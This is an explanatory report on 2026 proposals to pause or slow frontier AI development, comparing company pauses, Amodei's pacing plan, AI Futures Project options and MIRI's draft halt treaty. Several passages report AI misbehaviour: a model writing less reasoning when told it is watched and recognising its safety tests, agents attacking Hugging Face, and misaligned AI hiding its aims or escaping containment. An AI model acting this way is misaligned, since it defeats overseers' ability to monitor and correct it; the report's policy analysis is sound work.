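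OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment, where a model has more access to real systems. thezvi doubted whether they would be enough, but thought a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of current practice.

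By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its stronger requirements were slowing its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A company eager to resume has an incentive to find its own safety case convincing, so the rule would be a much stronger safeguard if an outside body had to accept the case first.

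### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, and public scores are too imprecise to estimate them from, since even a complete six-week stop would set a company back only about 1.7 points on the Epoch index.

OpenAI still ranked first on that index after the August pauses, since it released Astra in the same week as Claude Fable 5.1 and scored two points higher. Without the pauses, Astra might have come out sooner. But Anthropic was dealing with its own incidents that month, and OpenAI's longest hold affected future versions of Astra more than the upcoming release.

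OpenAI lost ground in the autumn. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored both Fable 5.1 and Astra at 53 on 7 September. By the end of the month, it scored Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The September pause can't have caused this, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only two days after the pause began and must have trained it earlier. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because it left the company without the model it had planned to compete with in October. By November, Anthropic and Google were competing for the top of the same ranking.

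Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the longest of the pauses with a stated length. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Stopping all work for six weeks would use up most of a seven-week lead, but Anthropic is continuing RL, internal use and sales. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving over 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference (running the finished models) to safety work.

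Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If a company introduced a new internal model every three months, this rule would keep its researchers on the older one about 15% of the time. The delay's effect on the race will start to show only when the delayed model would otherwise have come out, some time in 2027.

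These cases provide little evidence about the longer pauses that Bostrom and Greenblatt have in mind. Every pause of known length was shorter than the leader's seven-week lead in September, and other development continued during all of the pauses. Both companies had reason to slow down that summer, so neither had to pause while a rival continued at full speed. Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the pauses, or whether other developers had similar incidents and kept working.

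Anthropic may soon face a harder test. Its delay has both an end date and a standard to meet, and Amodei said it would last "at least" six weeks, so it could run longer. If the security and alignment work is unfinished in January, the company will have to choose between keeping to the date and meeting the standard, perhaps when Google or OpenAI is about to release something better.

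## Slowing by one to two years: the proposals of 2026

The pauses of 2026 were short enough for one developer to manage alone. That September, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both argued that the industry needed much more time. Anthropic's chief executive hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but the leading company was then about seven weeks ahead.

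A company can't gain one to two years by slowing down on its own, because it can postpone the first dangerous system only by the length of its lead. Its rivals would have to slow down too, and the proposals of 2026 are mostly about how to bring that about.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic too, although it measured the change from October 2025.

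His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He thought a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky had disagreed at the time. Greenblatt and Bostrom also want to save the slowdown for more capable systems. Amodei believes such systems have now arrived, whereas Greenblatt would wait until AI could take over AI research.

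According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), longer testing and what he calls "operational excellence". He also wants the public to have time to decide how people should use AI. More careful operations might have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins, but a company can improve its operations in weeks. Alignment and interpretability are the most likely to need a year or two.

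Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He does not want them to stop training. He hopes to gain a total delay of one to two years this way, and no single stop would need to last that long.

### The three steps, and the one Anthropic took alone

Amodei's plan starts with evaluators who work inside each frontier company and have about the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

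The commitment did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but Anthropic had not yet made that promise. The step it took alone was the one that gave up little or none of its lead. That step could still matter a great deal, because companies that cannot check on each other have little reason to trust an agreement.

In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss such limits. An existing law on cooperative research would protect the companies only partly, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

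The last step is coordination between democratic governments and authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

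### Slowing down until there are shared standards

Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's essay. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Monitoring worried him because OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, and its tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. The models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training. The models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that someone was reading it. It also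 recognised about half of its safety tests as tests.

Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become widely required conditions for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He didn't specify how many months a slowdown should last, only that a company would slow down until the standards existed and could then proceed as quickly as it could meet them.

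He also considered the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly to be that people will need them for defence. AI is becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and defenders have only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. This argument is weaker if everyone slows down, because the attackers' models then improve more slowly too. A harder problem for Pachocki is that a slowdown could delay new alignment methods, since progress on alignment has often come out of general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only when companies built models that reason in writing.

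The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July had asked for less. They wanted the US government to back international work on the tools and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees signed, from every frontier company in the United States. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, The Dossier reported in *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*.

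The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People can sign such a request even if they disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, were unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm. They still wanted the government to prepare, because it could not carry out a well-designed slowdown otherwise. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government first define when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

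### What a government could limit

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered a more detailed plan. The project, which also published *AI 2040*, had spent "the better part of a week" on it and called it tentative. The US government would enforce it, mostly through auditors with extensive access inside the companies. The plan has four options:

| Option | What the government limits | Suggested level |
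|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | All work on more capable frontier models | All computing power goes to serving customers |
| Shares of computing power | Computing power for capability research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Older AI for research | The models that may help with AI research | Only models that finished training about nine months earlier |
| Risk limit | The estimated risk each company creates | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month |

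The temporary stop is the simplest to enforce, and the government could use it while preparing something better. The government would then choose between limiting shares of computing power and limiting companies to older AI, and might later move to the risk limit.

Under the suggested shares, a company could use 5% of its computing power to make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the required safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% would. Because auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish its safety research. If it passed off capability research as safety research, it would be funding work that every competitor could use. The company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others. Otherwise, it could use the computing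 power set aside for customers to prepare its next model.

How much time would this gain? Suppose, for illustration, that progress depends only on computing power, which normally grows fourfold each year. Then:

months lost = 12 × ln(size of the cut) ÷ ln(4)

A company that halves its computing power for capability research loses six months, and one that cuts it to a tenth loses about 20 months. Either company loses that time only once, and then progresses at its old rate if its total computing power keeps growing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a large cut sets a company back less than people might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

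The AI Futures Project sees a drawback in fixed shares: they gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak. It would rather have the time late in an intelligence explosion, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety work. The nine-month rule fits that aim better because it has little effect if AI hardly speeds up research and a large effect if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Companies would also release models to the public before using them for their own AI research, so outsiders could discover problems first.

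The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best option if the government can run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and a company could lower its estimate by using a safer design, improving its monitoring or withdrawing a misaligned model. But the estimates would depend on the assessors' judgement, so companies would press the assessors for lower figures. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that an estimate was biased.

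Even this limit would permit a very high total risk. Three companies that each create a 1% risk every month would together create about a 42% risk over 18 months. That is close to the project's example, in which careful regulation lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. But in that example, 18 months is how long AI development takes at full speed to go from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. If the limit stretched this period by a year, the total risk at 1% a month per company would be about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% over the longer period would require a stricter monthly limit of about 0.6% per company.

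The project's staff agree that aggressive limits should start roughly when AI can fully automate programming. Their median forecasts for full automation range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all want the government to begin practising with milder limits, such as requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety.

### Why Chinese developers might slow down too

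The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

ChinaTalk reached similar figures in December. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. Besides distilling models, Chinese developers can use techniques that others have already proved, buy similar training tasks for less, and benefit from leaks and espionage. ChinaTalk built partly on the AI Futures Project's work, so the agreement between their figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

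Past progress can't show whether these estimates would hold during an American slowdown. Chinese companies copy partly because it takes fewer resources than original research, and they might do more of their own research if there were less to copy. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It also warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If they race to superhuman AI with poor security, China may steal it almost immediately, so a slowdown that gives American companies time to improve security could leave them with a larger lead.

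### Where "a year or two" comes from

These estimates show how much time a slowdown could buy. Suppose that a dangerous system is D months away at the leader's normal speed, and that its closest rival is L months behind. If the rival moves at r times its normal speed, the leader can delay the first dangerous system by at most:

extra months = (D + L) ÷ r − D

Amodei feared that agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, so the table uses 12 months for D. The rivals' speeds are invented.

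| Who slows down | Lead over the closest rival | Rival's speed | Most extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 7 weeks | Normal | 7 weeks |
| All the leading American companies | 7 months | Normal | 7 months |
| All the leading American companies | 7 months | ¾ of normal | 13 months |
| All the leading American companies | 7 months | ½ of normal | 26 months |

An extra year is therefore plausible if every leading American company slows down and China loses about a quarter of its speed as a result. Two years would require China to lose nearly half its speed, or to agree to slow down. The AI Futures Project likewise expects an American slowdown to gain "at most a year or so", and an international one to gain years or even decades.

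None of these proposals derives the one to two years from how long the safety work would take. Amodei says "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but does not tie that figure to how long particular alignment problems take to solve. The AI Futures Project bases its one-year figure on how long China would need to catch up. Greenblatt's Plan B also bases its one to three years on the time available, in this case the time a government could secure. Pachocki and the employees who signed the letter do not specify a length.

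The AI Futures Project's example suggests that the work would take longer. If its fall in risk from 75% to 40% came from one extra year, and each further year lowered the risk by the same proportion, the risk would still be 21% after two years and would take more than four years to fall below 5%. Later years might lower the risk by more, because researchers would have more capable AI to help them, or by less, because they would have solved the easier problems first. American companies could gain roughly a year or two by acting together, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

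### Why no company wants to go first

Rodriguez writes that each week a company holds back alone, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company believes that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to be the first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down.

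Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in his essay that he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole, especially in the short term. OpenAI still directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because it believes it cannot stay at the frontier otherwise. Rodriguez adds that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

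Amodei argued in September that the most effective way to slow down would be to regulate every American frontier company by law, because this would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. The AI Futures Project also sees a way to start without a law. If the companies trusted the same outside assessments, each could reduce its risk a little and watch whether the others followed. But any of them could return to racing, and the arrangement would then collapse.

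The dilemma does not rule out every voluntary step, since Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without a matching promise from OpenAI or Google.

### China, self-interest and the refusals

The New Indian Express points to a tension in Amodei's plan, which would slow the United States down while widening its lead over China. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. The newspaper compares this with a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. This suggests that Amodei should put more weight on sharing evidence of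 danger with Beijing, though chip controls could still help by slowing the sprint.

Critics also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The Dossier concludes that a deal with China would slow only the United States and calls it "unilateral technological disarmament". This is a fair objection to any deal that relied on satellites, but it may be too pessimistic about one that let inspectors inside. China has not offered to admit inspectors.

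Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, raised the more basic problem that nobody can measure the frontier (Schneider, Lambert and Sun, *ModelTalk*). If he is right, a limit on the speed of progress would be hard to enforce even inside the United States. Auditors could enforce the nine-month rule more easily, because they would mainly need to know when a model finished training and what the company used it for.

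Other critics suspect Amodei's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed to sell its shares days before an earlier call for a slowdown, in June. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and protect established ones. The magazine also objects to the choice of evaluators. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator.

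A leader does benefit from rules that freeze the order of the race. But Pachocki, who works for Anthropic's main rival, asked for much the same thing, as did hundreds of employees who don't run companies. The details of a law would be better evidence of its purpose than the motives of the people who proposed it. A waiting period before companies use new models for research would mostly restrict the companies furthest ahead in automating research, including Anthropic. A low threshold for calling a model "frontier" would mostly restrict companies that are further behind. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that Anthropic's draft bill covers models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's largest. If that is true, smaller companies have reason to complain.

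Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei within days. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg refused to join them, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. A voluntary agreement without Meta would leave the others competing with a company that had promised nothing, which strengthens Amodei's case for a law.

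Such a law needs the government's support, and President Trump rejected the idea. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the winner takes everything, slowing down for safety makes sense only when the danger is extreme or the lead is secure. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's state-run Global Times, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

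### What has followed since October

Governments have taken small steps towards the plan. Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in late September, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the hotline limits the speed of development.

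Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators access, but less than they promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies found full employee-like access too expensive and inconvenient, since they also have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who sees only part of a company can't rule out that it is breaking an agreement elsewhere.

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. The company has already used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

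The law would let a government agency set safety requirements for each level of capability and block companies from training or deploying models that did not meet them. According to Hot Air, Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power. The law resembles the shared standards Pachocki wanted, and like them it sets no length for a delay.

The law would also make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. If each model has to wait before it can help to build the next, the length of the wait limits how many generations can build on one another in a year:

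| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Progress that researchers must do without, at 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 6 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 90 days (Amodei's higher figure) | 4 | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 1.3 | 11 points | 23 points |

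The points are measured on the Epoch index. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, a rate of roughly ten a year, so its own rule would hardly restrict it at its current pace. The 14-day wait would mainly guard against a sudden chain of models improving each other within weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days could slow a company like Anthropic, depending on which models counted as significantly more capable. But none of the waits in Amodei's outline would by itself delay progress by close to a year, because researchers could keep working with models only two or three months old.

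Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi replied that Amodei had not explained why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong, and asked whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it.

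## Halting with no end date

Thezvi asked Amodei about an indefinite pause that every country and company joined. Several groups have already drafted proposals for one. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to align superintelligence, so these groups would end the pause when developers meet a condition, however long that takes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has a draft of an international ban, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also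 wants a halt now. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, development continues for several years before it stops.

| Proposal | When development stops | What stops | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book's draft treaty | Now | Anything that materially advances towards superintelligence | Left open |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Now, before AI can automate AI research | Large training runs, and research on more capable general AI | A record of solved alignment problems, consensus on methods, and strong controls on misuse |
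| PauseAI's proposal | Now | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Knowing how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control |
| *AI 2040* | When AI matches top human experts, in the mid-2030s | Further gains in capability | Very high confidence in alignment |

### A halt that starts now

Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would sign first and then bring in other countries. They would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement cites an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using those models, but a company could add at most 10^23 operations of further training, less than 1% of what GPT-4 took. The 2023 letter left such work on existing models unrestricted, as Altman complained at the time.

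Governments would enforce the limits by watching the chips. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second. If a smaller, unmonitored cluster of 16 ran at half that speed, a banned training run would take:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 trillion × ½) ≈ 126 million seconds, or four years

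Better algorithms would soon make this limit too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI's agreement therefore also bans research on better training methods for general AI and on more efficient AI chips. It allows narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

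Scher and colleagues want to stop now because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and because chips are getting harder to find as they spread. Once someone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI research, governments also have to control how people use it, as well as what companies train. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026, nine months after Scher and colleagues published their draft, so a ban on training alone may no longer be enough.

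They also reject Greenblatt's idea of having AI do much of the alignment work during a short pause. Like other sceptics, they doubt that any AI will be both capable enough to help and safe enough to use. They consider the idea an irresponsible gamble, though they do not claim it must fail.

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might need to last for decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. They suggest that governments lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success solving problems, there is a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

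Any major change would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt going. Under the book's draft treaty, any member state, however small, could block an amendment, although a majority of a 15-member council could adjust the training limits. The drafters deliberately left out a plan for resuming because they thought countries could agree to stop the race without first agreeing on what should follow.

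PauseAI would have an international agency approve large training runs, and would allow models more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. PauseAI says nobody should ever train such models if alignment turns out to be impossible. It also says even safe superintelligence would have to be under democratic control, because it would be too powerful for one company or country. A technical breakthrough alone would therefore not end the pause.

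### Continuing until AI matches the best human experts

In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments make a deal shortly before an intelligence explosion would have produced superintelligence in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it in both countries at the same time.

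Existing companies continue to train and sell AI up to that ceiling. Both countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment for several years. In about 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems control over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. The systems build superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander writes that this last step is quick only to suit the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the systems need that long to be sure.

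The pause comes when AI reaches the level of top experts, partly because the scenario assumes people can still contain AI at that level. The data centres' connections to the outside world are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the AI does, and researchers repeatedly test the security by attacking it. The scenario assumes these measures would probably not contain a superintelligence.

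They want the AI's help, so they don't stop earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that human researchers would probably need more than a decade without AI help (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). With a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, he thought a few years might be enough. Greenblatt, another co-author, also wants a company with a lead of a few months to pause at about this level, but his plan for a single company would give researchers months, while the agreement would give them years.

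Kokotajlo said a few months was probably too short because a misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Researchers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. If they still had not solved alignment, the pause could last indefinitely. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even if they did.

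### The dispute over stopping sooner

*AI 2040* treats an immediate halt as a serious option and calls it Plan S, for shutdown. In its preferred version, the halt lasts at least three to five years, after which development resumes more slowly than in Plan A. One author prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that an agreement would last. He puts the chance that it dissolves or becomes much less effective within five years at 35% to 40%, and stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

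If that risk stays the same in every five-year period, taking the middle of his range, the agreement would remain effective with these probabilities:

| Years after the agreement starts | Chance that it is still effective |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 30 | 6% |

On these figures, a halt that needed 30 years would probably fail. If the agreement broke down after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had three years of help from steadily better AI, while those under Plan S would still be using the old models. The estimate's author said that if the risk of a breakdown were very low, the plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

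But the companies would also be closer to superintelligence if Plan A broke down. The scenario proposes that both countries destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power. This would remove the extra chips but not the better models or the knowledge of how to build them. Under Plan S, the companies would restart from roughly where they had stopped. Stopping early therefore gives people more time after a breakdown, but less safety research before it.

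Some readers of *AI 2040* thought that Plan S would also be much easier to carry out. Officials would have one rule, to train no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is safe. Under Plan A, they would repeatedly have to decide whether the next increase in capability was safe, while companies pressed them to approve it. One reader added that letting AI get closer to dangerous capabilities might weaken an agreement, because it would pass a natural place to draw the line.

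Others doubted that people could control AI as good as the best human experts. One argued that millions of such systems would escape any political control, regardless of regulation and transparency. Another thought that AI was not gaining the skills whose shortage limits progress on alignment. If so, Plan A would accept more danger than Plan S without getting much more useful research. Greenblatt's case for a late pause also depends on whether AI is gaining those skills, which is still an unanswered question.

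The two sides also disagree about secrecy. *AI 2040* would make companies publish their AI research, so that outsiders could check it and safety researchers could use it. MIRI's agreement would make much of the same research illegal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another person warned in reply that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter preferred to let research continue but greatly restrict the supply of chips, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

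People who want a pause of decades also have to explain how they would use the time. One commenter proposed making people more intelligent, so that better researchers could work on alignment. One of the scenario's authors replied that it was almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence that much within 30 years. A smaller group of enhanced researchers might arrive sooner, but he worried that some of them would use their abilities to race towards superintelligence. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* also mentions making people more intelligent, as a last resort.

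### What happens to a company that halts alone

None of these groups expects one company to start an open-ended halt by itself. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI expects that no single company or country will pause, because the incentives to continue are too strong. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single company that stopped with the seven-week lead of September 2026 would fall behind much sooner.

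After that, the company could resume or let its rivals overtake it. The Plan C roadmap and Clymer's plan both include the second option, though not as the preferred one.

A company that accepted this could move all its researchers and computers to safety work and publish the results. Its rivals would be building the dangerous systems, so its work would be useful only if they adopted it. Stopping would also give governments evidence that the company believed its own warning. They might suspect that a chief executive who only talks about danger wants publicity or favourable rules, but they would have less reason to do so if the company had given up its lead and most of its future revenue.

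The company could not do this work at full strength for long. Open models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If that gap held, customers could download a model as good as the one the company was selling within half a year. The company would have less and less money for computing power and staff, and some of its best researchers might leave for rivals that still had frontier systems to study. It could keep testing its rivals' public models, but it would not see their weights or training unless they gave it access.

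A less careful rival might also ignore the company's published work, especially any method that slowed it down. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the company stays ahead and 40% if the rival overtakes it. The published work would have to cut the rival's risk by a quarter to make up for losing the lead.

The signal sent by stopping could change the result. Suppose the published work cuts the rival's risk by only a fifth, to 32%, but stopping also has some chance of persuading governments to adopt Plan A, under which Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. Stopping would then be safer if that chance were above 8%. If the rival ignored the work completely, the chance would have to be above 30%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence about whether stopping would persuade governments. The White House accord followed them, but it is voluntary, and neither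 company gave up its position.

The effect of stopping also depends on who takes over the lead. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI passed it, or the other way round, the new leader might be about as careful as the old one, and little would be lost. But if each new leader reached the same conclusion and stopped, the lead would eventually pass to a company that did not believe the warnings. A company should therefore try to persuade its closest rivals before it stops. It has a better case for stopping alone if it is convinced that nobody, including itself, can build the next system safely. Its lead then does little for safety, and stopping as a warning to others may be the most useful thing it can still do.

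### Secret projects

A longer halt gives someone more time to build superintelligence in secret. *AI 2040* expects the two countries to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records would help inspectors trace the others. It estimates that a project using the hidden chips would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040.

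This estimate depends on slow progress in algorithms. If the secret project's algorithms improved threefold a year, then in about three years it could do what the leading companies could do before the deal, despite having a thirtieth of the computing power. A small group with few chips for experiments would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than that. But *AI 2040* requires open research, which a secret project could read, though it also includes other measures to slow dangerous algorithmic progress. MIRI's ban on research offers more protection against such progress, if governments can enforce it.

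To enforce the halt, MIRI's agreement provides for interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could still work unnoticed on a different kind of AI. They also admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power far more.

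If a country builds forbidden AI, the agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The book's draft treaty acknowledges that this might not work, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. As an extra safeguard, it suggests that the United States and China install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut them down.

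### What people would go without

An early halt gives up the benefits of more capable AI, and Bostrom counts the people who die while waiting for them. In *AI 2040*, the economy grows by about 85% in a year by the early 2030s, and AI cures diseases soon afterwards. Under MIRI's agreement, none of this would happen on that schedule, because the halt would start before AI became that capable.

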